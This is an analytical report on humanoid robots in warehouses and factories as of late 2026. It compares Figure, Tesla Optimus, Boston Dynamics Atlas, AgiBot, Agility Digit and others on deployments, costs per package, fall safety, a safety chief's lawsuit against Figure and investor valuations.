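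The agreement shows that a serious buyer like GXO wants results from its own buildings, for each job and with its own staff and machines nearby, before it commits. A long livestream provides very little of this information. GXO also has a rental agreement with the robot maker Reflex Robotics, so it can compare at least three suppliers. None of them can assume that an agreement for one site will lead to a thousand-robot order.

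### Tesla's Optimus

At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Elon Musk said the company expected to be making "a very useful robot" at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. Tesla plans to start delivering Optimus to outside customers around the end of that year, according to 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), beginning with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs and moving into homes as output grows. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports a more ambitious remark, that Optimus could reach homes in about a year. The two timelines are hard to reconcile unless the first home robots are a small trial.

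Accounts of the Fremont production line also differ. 凤凰网科技 says the line has started making robots and has a target capacity of one million a year. Modern Robotics & A.I. says Tesla is still bringing the line into operation, with a long-run design capacity of one million. Hale (2026) notes in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that Musk gave no number of robots and that Tesla's own report has a dash instead of a capacity figure for Optimus. These accounts may all be accurate, because a line can produce its first few robots long before it has a capacity worth reporting.

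Tesla has also begun building a second, larger Optimus factory in Austin. Musk told shareholders that increasing production is much harder than designing the robot because nearly every component is new. Asked where Tesla would get the many millions of precision gears needed for a million robots, he said it was inventing new ways to make them. He also said the cost of making an Optimus was approaching the expected cost of the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, which sells from $29,990. If so, Tesla is aiming for roughly the same cost range as Figure.

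The largest gap in public information is what Optimus does in Tesla's own factories. Tesla has a great advantage because it owns car plants and doesn't have to persuade a customer to let a robot in. It could publish the number of robots at work, their jobs and their hours, as Figure partly did for BMW. At the meeting, Tesla instead gave dates and a forecast that Optimus could one day bring in about 80% of its revenue. It currently reports no revenue from Optimus. The late-2027 date matches the one Musk gave in October, but Tesla has often missed its dates for other products.

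### The apple and the table

Musk had started an argument with Adcock two weeks earlier. At a summit on 18 November, he said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged, and gave the example of a robot that could no longer find an apple once someone moved the table. Five days later, Adcock posted a 41-second clip in which a Figure 03 picked up an apple, then found it again after a person moved the table. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that he called the performance "zero shot and fully autonomous".

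Musk was describing a real weakness. A policy trained on recordings in which the apple is always in the same place can learn to reach for that place, and nobody watching would notice until the apple moved. Adcock's clip shows that Figure 03 can handle the case Musk chose, but it is a poor test because Figure picked the room, the apple and the distance, and one success on video doesn't show how many attempts came before it.

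Figure had better evidence than the apple demonstration. In the May livestream, packages arrived in a different position nearly every time, so a robot that reached for a memorised spot would have failed within seconds. Conditions varied even more in the trials in 30 rented homes, where the whole room changed, and Figure reported the failures as well as the successes. Adcock probably chose the apple because it answered Musk directly and took less than a minute to watch.

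By "staged", Musk could mean that a person is secretly steering the robot, that engineers arranged the scene so that a fragile policy works, or that the company published only its best take. The apple clip is mainly relevant to the second. Musk, who is trying to sell a competing robot, gave no evidence of how many companies do any of these. He promised an authentic Optimus demonstration within a month or two, or by about mid-January 2027. It would be more informative if someone outside Tesla chose the objects and where to put them, and if Tesla reported every attempt.

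### Atlas at Hyundai

Hyundai Motor Group, which owns most of Boston Dynamics, is also a customer for the company's Atlas robot. Hyundai plans to deploy about 25,000 of the robots over the next few years to help build cars at Hyundai and Kia plants around the world. Atlas is still being trained.

In June 2026 Hyundai began trial operations at a robot training centre on the site of its car plant near Savannah, Georgia, and fully opened it on 22 September. Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* that the building imitates a real production area. Atlas is learning to prepare materials and sequence parts, much the same job that Figure 03 is trying at BMW. Trainers teleoperate the robots, according to IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026). Hyundai has not published how many robots are in training, their speed or their success rate.

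Hyundai plans for Atlas to start sequencing parts at the Georgia plant in 2028 and assembling them by 2030. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reported in November that the robot was still learning and verifying its tasks there. BMW let Figure's robots into a working plant about three years before Hyundai plans to do so with Atlas. Hyundai may be more cautious, or it may need a higher success rate because it plans to use thousands of robots instead of a handful.

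Hardware is probably not holding Atlas back. It can lift up to 50 kilograms, or 30 continuously, and reach 2.3 metres. Its battery lasts about four hours, similar to Figure 03's, but Atlas can walk to a station and swap the battery itself. If a swap takes a few minutes, one Atlas could work nearly a full day, whereas Figure's station in May needed other robots to take over while one charged. Hyundai would then need fewer robots for each job, as long as Atlas is as reliable on the production line as its specifications suggest.

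Hyundai also plans an American factory that can build 30,000 robots a year. It could build the 25,000 robots for Hyundai and Kia in ten months, so the company must expect other buyers. The first outside test of Atlas will begin in early 2027 at GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer that already uses Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot. The test is partly meant to find out which jobs Atlas could do in a chip plant. The two companies have not announced an order.

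### Where the Chinese robots go

Chinese companies make far more humanoids than American companies do, but it is hard to find out how many of these robots are doing factory work. AgiBot completed its 15,000th robot on 28 June 2026, less than three months after its 10,000th, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026). That is more than 50 a day, a rate Figure has talked about but doesn't seem to have sustained. But AgiBot's total includes all its "embodied" robots, not only its humanoids.

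Helen Fang of HSBC estimates that China will ship roughly three times as many humanoids in 2026 as in 2025. She puts about 50% of demand in factories, 30% in government and private programmes, and 20% in exhibitions and demonstrations. The government and private programmes may include research and data collection, but her estimate doesn't include separate figures for these, or for the shares of factory demand held by AgiBot, UBTech and Unitree.

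Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, told Bloomberg that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025, but that the number actually working was in the low thousands. Buyers wanted most of the rest for entertainment. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) likewise described the uses so far as mostly trials and prototypes.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to if "in factories" describes who bought the robots rather than the work they do. A carmaker may buy twenty humanoids and spend a year collecting data from them in a practice area. All twenty would count as factory demand, although none had made anything for a customer. Atlas is now at this practice stage in Georgia.

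The higher estimate seems too high. If most of the 20,000 robots in 2025 were Chinese and shipments tripled, half of the 2026 total would be 20,000 to 30,000 factory robots. But China's industry ministry and the regulator of its state-owned companies are aiming only for the capacity to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026. That target would be strange if two or three times as many were already at work. A few thousand to perhaps 10,000 seems more likely, though nobody has published a count. In China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), AgiBot's executives called 2026 the first year of real deployment, after a period of proving the technology.

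### AgiBot's six days and Xiaomi's eight hours

About a month after Figure's livestream ended, AgiBot streamed its G2 robots working at a tablet factory in Nanchang, whereas Figure had streamed from its own headquarters. AgiBot's stream lasted six days and covered 17,000 tablets, with a success rate of 99.99%, according to CNN Indonesia's *Disiarkan Live Streaming, Robot Humanoid Rakit 17 Ribu Tablet!* (2026). Wojciechowska (2026), in *Roboty humanoidalne zmieniają przemysł. AGIBOT G2 udowadnia skuteczność w prawdziwej fabryce!*, also reports a rate close to 100%.

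CNN Indonesia says in its headline that the robots assembled the tablets, but this probably overstates their work. Gasgoo describes the G2's job at a plant in Nanchang as loading and unloading for a testing process. It names the operator as Hprose, while CNN Indonesia names Longcheer Technology, so the two may not be describing the same plant. If they are, the robot puts a finished or nearly finished tablet into a test machine and takes it out again. Many electronics factories still use people for this work, which is useful but much simpler than assembly.

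If AgiBot's robots worked day and night, they handled a tablet about every 30 seconds. Figure 03 took 2.9 seconds per package, but the speeds aren't directly comparable, because the test machine may have set AgiBot's pace and a tablet has to go into its slot exactly. AgiBot's success rate of 99.99% allows about two failures in 17,000 tablets, while in May Figure was still aiming for 90% of packages to land with the label facing the scanner. AgiBot's task was more regular, since every tablet of a given model is the same shape, and the company has not published its definition of success or how often a person helped. Still, the result suggests that factories can now get very high reliability from these robots on a narrow enough job.

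The G2 also has wheels instead of legs. Companies and journalists generally call it a humanoid because it has two arms and a human-like upper body, but its success is not evidence in favour of walking. Figure compared its robots with fixed arms but left out wheeled competitors like the G2.

The Nanchang plant had been preparing since December 2025, when a G2 arrived for stress tests and adjustment to the site. AgiBot delivered its 15,000th robot, also a G2, to the same operator on the day the robot was completed. The six-day stream followed about half a year of work at the site, far longer than the 48 hours Adcock has said Figure might need to set up for a new customer.

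Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, has reported that its humanoids sorted parts for an eight-hour shift at its own car factory. Their success rate rose from 90.2% in March to 98% by July, according to *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026). Xiaomi trained the underlying model on 100,000 hours of data from real robots. The improvement is encouraging, but one failure in 50 is still a lot on a car line, and the target for Figure 02 at BMW was more than 99%.

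Nexithon Technologies mentions another eight-hour trial, in which what it calls PIABOT's G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error and cut the cycle time for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. The name may be a misprint for AgiBot, whose robot has the same model number. The figures are at least consistent with each other, since 2,283 tasks in eight hours is one every 12.6 seconds. It is a good result, though a robot that fails once in a thousand tasks on average would still have about a one-in-ten chance of completing that many without an error.

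### Comparing the deployments

The table covers the robots with a known site or plan, plus Figure 02's pilot at BMW for comparison. It has no column for human help because none of the companies listed has published how often people had to intervene.

| Robot and site | Task | Robots | In service | Published output | Terms | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, GXO, Georgia | Moving totes to conveyors | 3 | Since June 2024 | Over 100,000 totes | Multi-year rental | Two more sites in early 2027 |
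| Digit, Toyota Canada | Repetitive production-line work | 3 in April 2026, 7 contracted | 2026, after a pilot | Unpublished | Rental | Remaining robots |
| Digit, Schaeffler, US | Unpublished | 3 or 8 | By December 2025 | Unpublished | Unpublished | More plants by 2030 |
| Digit, Mercado Libre, Texas | Handling goods for orders | Unpublished | Agreement in December 2025 | Unpublished | Commercial agreement | Possibly Latin America |
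| Apollo, GXO | Picking, moving, packing, sorting | Unpublished | Not yet | Unpublished | Letter of intent to rent up to 1,000 | Trials in 2027 |
| Optimus, Tesla | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Tesla's own robots | Outside deliveries around end of 2027 |
| Atlas, Hyundai, Georgia | Sequencing, in training | Unpublished | Not yet | Unpublished | Same corporate group | Factory work in 2028 |
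| AgiBot G2, Nanchang | Loading and unloading for tests | Unpublished | On site since December 2025 | 17,000 tablets in six days | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Figure 02, BMW | Loading sheet metal | 2 | 2025, ended | 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours | Price undisclosed | Figure 03 now trying sequencing |

The robots do different tasks, so their totals in the output column are not comparable. A tote may weigh 16 kilograms and need carrying across a floor, a sheet-metal part has to be placed to within five millimetres, and a tablet has to fit into a test slot. Dividing each total by the hours would not show which robot was better.

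Hours in paid service are a fairer measure, because an hour on a customer's site is roughly comparable across tasks, and a paying customer presumably wants the robot there. By this measure, Agility is well ahead of Figure. Its Digit robots have worked 65,000 hours, about 50 times the 1,250 that Figure 02 worked at BMW. The filings suggest that customers paid full rent for only a small part of those hours, but even a tenth would be five times Figure's total. Apptronik, Tesla and Boston Dynamics have published no paid hours.

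The number of robots at each site is also comparable, and small everywhere. No customer in the table has confirmed using more than three Digits, and BMW's pilot used two Figure robots. At that scale, the maker's engineers can attend to each robot individually. A site with 50 robots would need most of them to run for days without help, which none of these deployments has tested yet.

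## How warehouse operators and roboticists judged it

Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, gave the most widely repeated verdict on the livestream. She was impressed that the robots seemed to go so long without a failure, but thought they still looked more like a "science project" than machines ready for a logistics centre, according to Humanoid.guide. She cited the errors she saw on camera and the narrowness of the task. AI Brief's *Figure AI turns a package-sorting robot into a 24-hour livestream test* (2026) dates the Business Insider article that quoted her to the morning of 15 May, less than two days into the run. The robots then kept the same pace for about 160 more hours, which strengthens her praise but doesn't weaken her criticism, because repeating one task for longer cannot show that a robot can do the rest of the job.

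### The case in Figure's favour

Scott Walter's challenge gave the run some credibility that a planned publicity film would have lacked. He demanded proof that the robots could work an eight-hour shift on their own. Adcock answered, "We already do this every day at Figure," and promised a livestream for the next day, according to RoboHorizon's *Figure CEO Claims 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts, Vows Livestream to Prove It* (2026). If the exchange was as spontaneous as it looked, Figure had no time to train a new policy, and viewers probably saw roughly what the robots did in routine testing. An outsider had also set the length of the test, though Figure chose everything else.

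After the stream had run for 110 hours, the newsletter The Rundown Robotics called it "the clearest proof yet" that one humanoid platform could do a repetitive job for days at about human pace. That seems right as a description of the public evidence. The newsletter also said the run strengthened the case for "dark" warehouses with hardly any people. That is a much bigger claim, since somebody has to deal with the packages the robots drop, misread or can't pick up.

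The most careful favourable assessment, *Where autonomy works*, predates the run. This survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated robots on specific jobs, including handling packages on a conveyor. For that job it relied on an hour-long uncut video of a Figure robot with a claimed accuracy of 95%. Epoch AI classed the task as "validated in lab", the middle of five levels, because it knew of no robot doing it at a real site, but thought the robot was already reliable enough for real work of limited scope. The livestream supports that judgement, since it showed a faster robot working for 200 times as long. It doesn't move the task up a level, because the next level requires work in the real world and the robot was still at Figure's headquarters.

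Epoch AI judged speed more harshly, estimating that the robot in the video was about four times slower than an average worker. If this was the June 2025 robot, which took 4.05 seconds per package, the worker would need about one second. That seems too fast for a job that includes finding the label and turning the package over. Figure's benchmark for a person is three seconds, and the intern who raced the robots in May took about 2.55 while he was at the belt. If Epoch AI is right, though, the robots in May were still nearly three times slower than a worker, and "human performance" was a considerable exaggeration.

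### A competitor's objections

At an event in San Francisco, someone asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility about the livestream, and he replied, "Congratulations. We did that two years ago." He meant Digit's work for customers such as GXO, Schaeffler and Amazon. Hurst was right that Agility had reached paying customers first. But Digit carries totes, which are similar in shape and don't need turning to face a scanner, while Figure's robots handled loose boxes and floppy bags at more than 1,200 an hour. Agility has not published anything comparable for Digit's hands. Still, what Agility had shown was more valuable to a customer.

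In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, published two weeks after the run ended, he said that people who see a robot arm dance think it looks cool, but when they see a humanoid dance, they assume it can do whatever else a dancing person could. He accused many startups of exploiting this mistake to raise money.

The same thing can happen with packages. A person who has fed a sorter for eight hours can also clear a jam, tape up a split box, and tell a supervisor that the scanner has stopped working. Practically every adult can do these things, so nobody needs to test for them. A viewer who sees a robot with a head and a name tag feeding the sorter may assume it can do them too, although the policy controlling it might not have been trained on any of them. Hurst has an obvious interest in making Figure's videos look less impressive, and his own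 company sells a robot with a head, two arms and two legs. But his argument doesn't depend on trusting him. A pair of arms on a steel post working the same 200 hours would have had equally good throughput, but far fewer people would have concluded that warehouse workers were about to lose their jobs.

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that the real measure of a robot is "quantitative, large-scale evaluations" in real environments. He said it is harder for a robot to pour wine from any bottle into any glass anywhere than to pour one glass. The livestream included nearly 250,000 attempts, but all of them were at one belt. Figure's trials in 30 rented homes came much closer to what he described, though they consisted of only 420 attempts.

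Dipam Patel, a doctoral student in computer science at Purdue University, suggested that viewers check whether the robot is explicitly described as autonomous, whether it has worked in that place before, and whether the video has been sped up. The May run does well on the first and third checks, since Adcock explicitly denied teleoperation and a live broadcast plays at normal speed. It does badly on the second, because the robots were doing a familiar job in Figure's own building.

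### What a warehouse would need before buying

Operators' requirements are easier to find in their trials and contracts than in comments on the livestream. GXO plans to judge Apollo on productivity, safety and operations together, and its chief executive has said that humanoids have not yet earned the company a return. When Amazon tested Digit at a warehouse in Sumner, Washington, in 2024, it watched how well the robots communicated with its other warehouse systems and how its workers felt about them, according to Del Rey (2024) in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, and the robot revolution to end hard work*. Jungco wrote that buyers would want to see Figure repeat the performance at real sites, with data on safety, uptime and cost.

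Exceptions are the packages and events that the normal routine doesn't cover, such as a leaking bottle, a torn label, or two boxes taped together. If one package in a hundred needed a person, a hub with twenty stations, each handling 1,250 packages an hour, would have 250 exceptions an hour. At 15 seconds each, they would keep one worker fully occupied. This is manageable if the robot recognises a package it shouldn't handle and puts it aside. If it squeezes the leaking bottle and sets it on the belt, someone may have to stop the line and clean it. Epoch AI describes a sensible arrangement at Amazon, where a fixed arm called Vulcan picks and stows stock and calls for a person when it can't manage an item.

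Uptime is the share of scheduled hours in which a station is working. An uptime of 98% over 24 hours means about 29 minutes lost. If the station loses them in half-minute pauses through the day, packages wait a little and the belt catches up. A single 29-minute stoppage just before the trucks depart would leave about 600 packages behind. An operator therefore needs to know the uptime, how long the stoppages last, and how quickly someone can restart the station. Figure's relay is useful because a fresh robot stands nearby, but it won't help if all the robots run the same policy and get stuck on the same awkward pile.

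The robot also has to exchange messages with the warehouse's software. Typically, one system tracks orders and stock, and another runs the belts and sorters. A robot at an induction station must receive a signal when the sorter has stopped or is full, and must report when it is stuck. For picking or sequencing, it needs an instruction for every item and has to confirm that it took the right one. Viewers in May saw none of this, since the belt apparently led back to the chute. Suppliers of warehouse machinery do this software work routinely, but it takes weeks or months at each site, and the customer pays for it directly or indirectly.

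### What each package would cost

Figure has published few of the numbers that determine whether a humanoid saves money at an induction station. In the following example, three robots take turns at a station that handles 1,250 packages an hour, as in May, and one worker looks after ten such stations. The worker costs the employer $26 an hour, the midpoint of Sankar's estimate of $24 to $28. A person at the belt handles 1,200 packages an hour, Figure's benchmark.

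The robot's price is the hardest number to choose. The low figure is Adcock's aspiration of $300 a month, plus $200 a month that the example adds for maintenance. The high figure is Agility's rent for Digit 5, $8,500 a month including maintenance. The middle figure is a purchase at $150,000, the production cost that Del Rey reported from a January 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate. Manufacturing has probably become cheaper since then, but a seller would also want a profit. The example spreads the purchase over three years and adds 10% a year for maintenance.

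| Cost per package, in US cents | Day and night, all week | Two shifts, weekdays | One shift, weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots at $300 a month plus maintenance | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Robots bought for $150,000 each | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| Robots at $8,500 a month | 3.0 | 6.1 | 12.0 |
| Person at $26 an hour | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Whether the robots are cheaper than the worker depends on their price and how many hours they work. At Adcock's price they are cheaper on any schedule, while at Agility's they are more expensive even running nonstop. The robots would match the worker's cost per package at a total of about $6,000 a month each if they ran day and night, $2,800 on two weekday shifts, or $1,400 on one. The worker's cost per package stays the same on every schedule because the employer pays only for hours worked, whereas an idle robot still costs money.

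The wage matters much less. Raising it from $24 to $28 increases the person's cost per package from 2.0 to 2.3 cents. A robot that worked 10% faster would cut its cost per package by around a tenth, which is small beside the seventeenfold difference between the cheapest and the most expensive robot. The number of robots can matter more. On the busiest schedule, a fourth robot would raise the cost per package of the $150,000 machines from 2.0 to 2.6 cents, making the person cheaper. Two robots might be enough for a single shift, but at $8,500 a month they would still cost 8.1 cents per package.

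Once the robots are cheap, whether they save money depends on how many workers supervise them. One worker for ten stations adds only 0.2 cents per package. With one worker at every station, even the $300 robots would cost slightly more than having that worker do the job. There is little public evidence on how many supervisors the robots actually need. Figure sent five to ten employees to BMW's plant in June 2026 to help film a promotional video, according to *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* (周, 2026), a Chinese article based on a Forbes investigation. Four robots appeared in the video, but BMW said only one of them had done the work. A film shoot needs more staff than a normal shift, so this isn't a fair measure of supervision, but it is another reason to want the number from Figure.

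At a site with a single scanner, errors could also be expensive. If the robots turn 90% of labels the right way, the rate Figure was aiming for in May, and a person needs ten seconds to fix each mistake, the corrections add 0.7 cents per package. That is nearly double the total cost per package of the cheapest robots running day and night. Workers make mistakes too, at a rate nobody measured in May, so not all of the 0.7 cents should count against the robots.

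The example also relies on Figure's benchmark for human speed. If an average worker instead handles a package in about one second, as Epoch AI's comparison implies, the cost of human labour falls to 0.7 cents. Only the $300 robots could then compete, and only if they worked at least two shifts.

Live in the Future's *Figure AI's Robots Sorted 250,000 Packages in 200 Hours* gives a more optimistic estimate, that a three-robot station costs 34% less than human workers when it runs for several days. With the assumptions used here, each robot would have to cost about $3,700 a month in total to save that much. That is possible, though well below Agility's price. The article is not very reliable on other details. It reports that the robots worked another 190 hours after the contest with the intern, but the contest took place on the fifth day of a 200-hour run.

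Buyers often ask how long a machine takes to pay for itself. Three robots at $150,000 would pay for themselves in about 2.7 years if they worked day and night, or nearly eight years on two weekday shifts, not counting installation. Figure retired its second model after about 15 months. Owners could keep using their robots after a new model appeared, but they would need spare parts and software from Figure for much longer than the company has so far kept a model in service. Renting moves most of that risk to the maker, which helps explain why GXO rents.

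### Machines without legs

The livestream invited comparison with a human worker, but an operator can also buy a machine designed for conveyor belts. One option is a fixed robot arm, usually with suction cups, that picks parcels from a pile and places them on the sorter. Another is a singulator, a bed of short belts or rollers that run at different speeds under a camera. It speeds up the parcel in front and holds back the ones behind, until they leave in single file with gaps between them. A singulator moves many parcels at once but doesn't turn them over, so the site needs scanners on several sides or a person to turn parcels whose labels are out of sight. Soft bags that cling together are also harder to separate this way.

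Fixed arms and other single-purpose robots already have a track record at working sites, which Figure lacks. Vulcan picks and stows at close to human speed, according to Epoch AI, and handles both books and bags of sweets. Stretch, a wheeled Boston Dynamics robot that unloads boxes from containers, appears to be faster than a person. Epoch AI estimates its price at $300,000 to $500,000 and, after interviewing roboticists, puts reliability in such warehouse work above 99% and possibly at 99.9%. However, Vulcan works in an area without people and can hardly move from its place, and an employee has to bring Stretch to the container. Neither does quite the same job as Figure's robots did in May, so their results show the standard warehouse machines can reach but don't establish which robot is best at package induction.

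The relay puts humanoids at a disadvantage against a fixed machine, which draws its power from the wall and doesn't require an operator to buy two more that stand on chargers. Suppose a fixed machine handled the same 1,250 packages an hour, needed the same supervision, ran two weekday shifts and lasted five years. With 10% a year for maintenance, an operator could pay about $340,000 for it and break even. On the same terms, three humanoids would have to cost no more than about $113,000 each. A fixed machine may also be faster, as a member of the hobbyists' mailing list argued in May.

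Zalando's returns operation shows that robots without legs can handle awkward items. The online fashion retailer now uses two-armed robots from Sereact, a German startup, at warehouses in Greven, Germany, and Świebodzin, Poland (Popa, 2026, *Sereact’s two-armed robots start sorting Zalando returns in Europe*). CEVA Logistics runs both sites and rents the robots as a service. Returned clothes often arrive crumpled and badly packed, so the robots have to grasp and identify items they have not seen before. Sereact says its software needs no training for each product. Staff now supervise the stations, check quality and handle exceptions.

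This is a good counterexample to the idea that handling varied goods requires a humanoid, because the robots already handle them in live operations, and the objects are arguably harder than Figure's packages. The evidence has familiar weaknesses. Zalando has invested in Sereact, and Popa gives no hourly rate, error rate or number of robots. CEVA says the robots sort faster and with fewer manual steps, but without a rate, their speed can't be compared with the 1,250 packages an hour in May.

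Makers of humanoids reply that their robots can change jobs. A parcel hub may sort intensively for one shift and then go quiet, leaving a bolted-down arm idle until the next evening. A humanoid could walk over to the trucks or the packing benches. In the cost example, at a total of $2,000 a month per robot, the station would lose money on one shift and save money on two. A robot that filled the second shift with another job would therefore save money, provided that it was about as productive at both jobs.

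But so far this is mostly a hope. The robot needs a reliable policy for every job, and Figure's livestream showed only one. The busy periods also have to fall at different times, and they may not, because a hub that is receiving many parcels usually has many to unload and load as well. Changing jobs may not require legs, either. Brad Porter, the former Amazon robotics chief, now runs Cobot, whose robot has a wheeled base that moves in any direction and arms that can lift boxes and trays. He told Del Rey that this design costs less and is more practical for many tasks. Cobot competes with the humanoid makers and had announced no customers at the time, so his claim warrants the same scepticism as theirs.

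Operators are also more willing to rebuild their warehouses than advocates of humanoids assume. Epoch AI reports that Staples Canada replaced the conveyors in its largest fulfilment centre with robots, even though the centre handles almost half of the company's online orders. Epoch AI concludes that the humanoid form is rarely the best for an industrial job. Its reasoning is strongest for large sites, where a single task can keep a specialised machine busy all year. A small warehouse with four hours of sorting a day and a dozen other chores has more to gain from one robot that can do several of them, but it also has fewer technicians to maintain the robot.

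### Why a balancing robot can't just switch off

When an ordinary industrial robot loses power, brakes lock its joints and a person can walk up to it. A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay balanced, so it falls when the power is cut, and it may fall on a worker who pressed the stop button because it was too close.

The fall itself can be serious. If a rigid object as tall as Figure 03, with its weight spread evenly, tips over from standing, its top hits the floor at about 7 metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A robot whose joints go limp would crumple and land differently, so this is only a rough guide to the danger. A falling robot could hit anyone closer than its height plus whatever an outstretched arm adds.

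The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. The second method suits a humanoid better, because it could kneel or sit down before its motors switch off. But kneeling takes time and requires a working balance controller, and an emergency stop has to work even if that controller has failed. A designer can add a separate backup controller, or joints that give way slowly without power, but either adds weight, expense and parts. People can also stay out of the robot's range, as they do with Digit today.

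ISO's safety standard for balancing robots is still a draft, so buyers have no agreed test for whether such a robot can work next to people. Each site's safety staff have to make their own assessment, as BMW's are doing with Figure. That slows sales, particularly to companies with many sites, and approval at one plant may count for little at another. With a final standard, makers would know what they have to prove, though the standard alone would not make the robots safe.

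Homes are a harder case. 周 reports that Rodney Brooks, who helped create the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks humanoids are far from safe enough for homes and would not let one near his grandchildren. A roboticist interviewed by Scientific American was more optimistic about timing, having cut an estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. The roboticist thought the industry planned to make robots so valuable that society would accept their risks, as it does with cars and bicycles. Customers might accept the risks of a machine they choose to buy, but warehouse workers don't choose the machines beside them, so their employer can't justify injuries by pointing to the machines' usefulness.

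### The lawsuit by Figure's former safety chief

Robert Gruendel, Figure's head of product safety until the company dismissed him in 2025, sued it on 21 November that year in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He says Figure fired him abruptly, days after he raised safety concerns with its executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). His complaint also accuses Figure of rejecting several of his proposals to reduce risks because it wanted to get a robot to market quickly. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports that he is suing for whistleblower retaliation.

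Part of the dispute concerns the plan to put robots in homes. According to 周, Gruendel says Adcock asked him in early 2025 what this would take. Gruendel drew up a roadmap focused on detecting nearby objects, so that the robot would not hit people or animals, but Adcock did not answer his messages about it. When Gruendel pushed for measures to reduce the risk, he says, another executive warned him that Adcock would be furious. These details come from Gruendel's side of a lawsuit over his dismissal, and he has a reason to present the company badly. He also had direct knowledge of its safety work and more than 20 years of experience with robot safety, according to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*.

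Mike Kalil writes that Gruendel's best-known allegation, that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, rests on tests of Figure 02. The livestream used Figure 03, which has softer outer parts. Padding probably makes a blow less harmful by spreading it over a larger area and a longer time, but how much less depends on the arm's speed and weight.

That strength would not be unusual in a factory. Standard six-axis arms can kill someone, and car plants have used them for decades by keeping people behind fences. The allegation matters because Figure wants its robots to work without fences, where safety depends on the robot detecting a person and limiting its own force. If Gruendel is right that Figure neglected this safety work, a customer could still use the robots in a closed-off station, like other dangerous machines, but would lose part of the reason for buying a humanoid.

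Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. As of early December 2026, more than a year after he filed the suit, none of the allegations had been tested at trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Customers can ask Figure for its impact-test results before a verdict and have their own safety engineers repeat the tests on a Figure 03.

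## What investors made of it

Investors valued Figure at $39 billion in September 2025, eight months before the livestream, so that number can't reflect their reaction to the 200-hour run, although coverage in late 2026 still used it. The later actions of investors and gamblers are better evidence of how they judged the run, but much less money was openly at stake.

### The $39 billion round

Figure announced "more than $1 billion in committed capital" at a post-money valuation of $39 billion, meaning the value of the company including the new money. Parkway Venture Capital led the round. The other investors included Nvidia, Macquarie Capital, Salesforce, the investment arms of Intel, Qualcomm, LG and T-Mobile, and Brookfield, which also has a stake in Figure's customer Catalyst. Figure had raised $675 million in February 2024 at a valuation of $2.6 billion, according to Sacra, so its valuation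 rose fifteenfold in 19 months.

Figure's $39 billion valuation applies the price of the newly sold shares to all the others, so nobody paid that amount. At that price, $1 billion buys about 2.6% of the company. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which let them recover their money before founders and staff if the company is sold for a low price. If Figure's investors did so, the ordinary shares were worth less than the new ones, and $39 billion was too high even by the investors' own reckoning.

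The valuation is evidence that some experienced buyers thought a small stake was worth the risk. They could have thought so even if they expected Figure to fail. If an investor saw a 5% chance that Figure would one day be worth $1 trillion and a 95% chance that it would be worth nothing, its expected value would be $50 billion, before any discount for the years of waiting. A valuation of $39 billion could look reasonable to that investor.

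The round is very weak evidence of what the robots could do at the time. When it closed, Figure's work for BMW involved two robots, and its best published sorting speed was 4.05 seconds per package. Five months earlier, Fortune had described the BMW agreement as a signal to venture investors that Figure was a company to watch, but had disputed Adcock's account of the work in the same article. Investors who researched the company therefore knew about the dispute and invested anyway.

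Parkway's general partners, Jesse Coors-Blankenship and Gregg Hill, called the amount raised and the valuation "a powerful validation of Figure's progress", according to The Robot Report. But Parkway had backed Figure from its earliest days, and it led the round, so it presumably helped set the price. An offer from an investor with no earlier stake would have been better validation.

### New money after the run

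Coors-Blankenship also pointed out in May that the packages were going round in a loop, which made the package count less impressive. The remark was candid for someone with so much invested in Figure, and more useful than praise would have been.

Figure's cash balance suggests that investors have put in more money than the company has announced. Sacra and *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale* (Koetsier, 2026) both put the total raised at about $1.9 billion. Yet in November 2026 Adcock reported just over $2 billion in the bank, after Figure had paid engineers for four years and built a thousand robots. Either the 2025 round ended well above $1 billion or more money arrived later, perhaps as loans. If there were new investors, the price they paid would be the best evidence of how the livestream affected Figure's value, but it isn't public.

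The one known new shareholder is Nscale, a British cloud company that is taking an equity stake as part of its September 2026 agreement to supply Figure with computing (Dina, 2026, *Nscale Figure deal*). Nvidia has invested in both Figure and Nscale and makes the chips that Nscale will use, so some of the money it put into Figure may return to it through Nscale's chip purchases. Such arrangements are legal and have become common in AI, but this one gives Nvidia and Nscale a reason to support Figure that has little to do with how well its robots handle packages.

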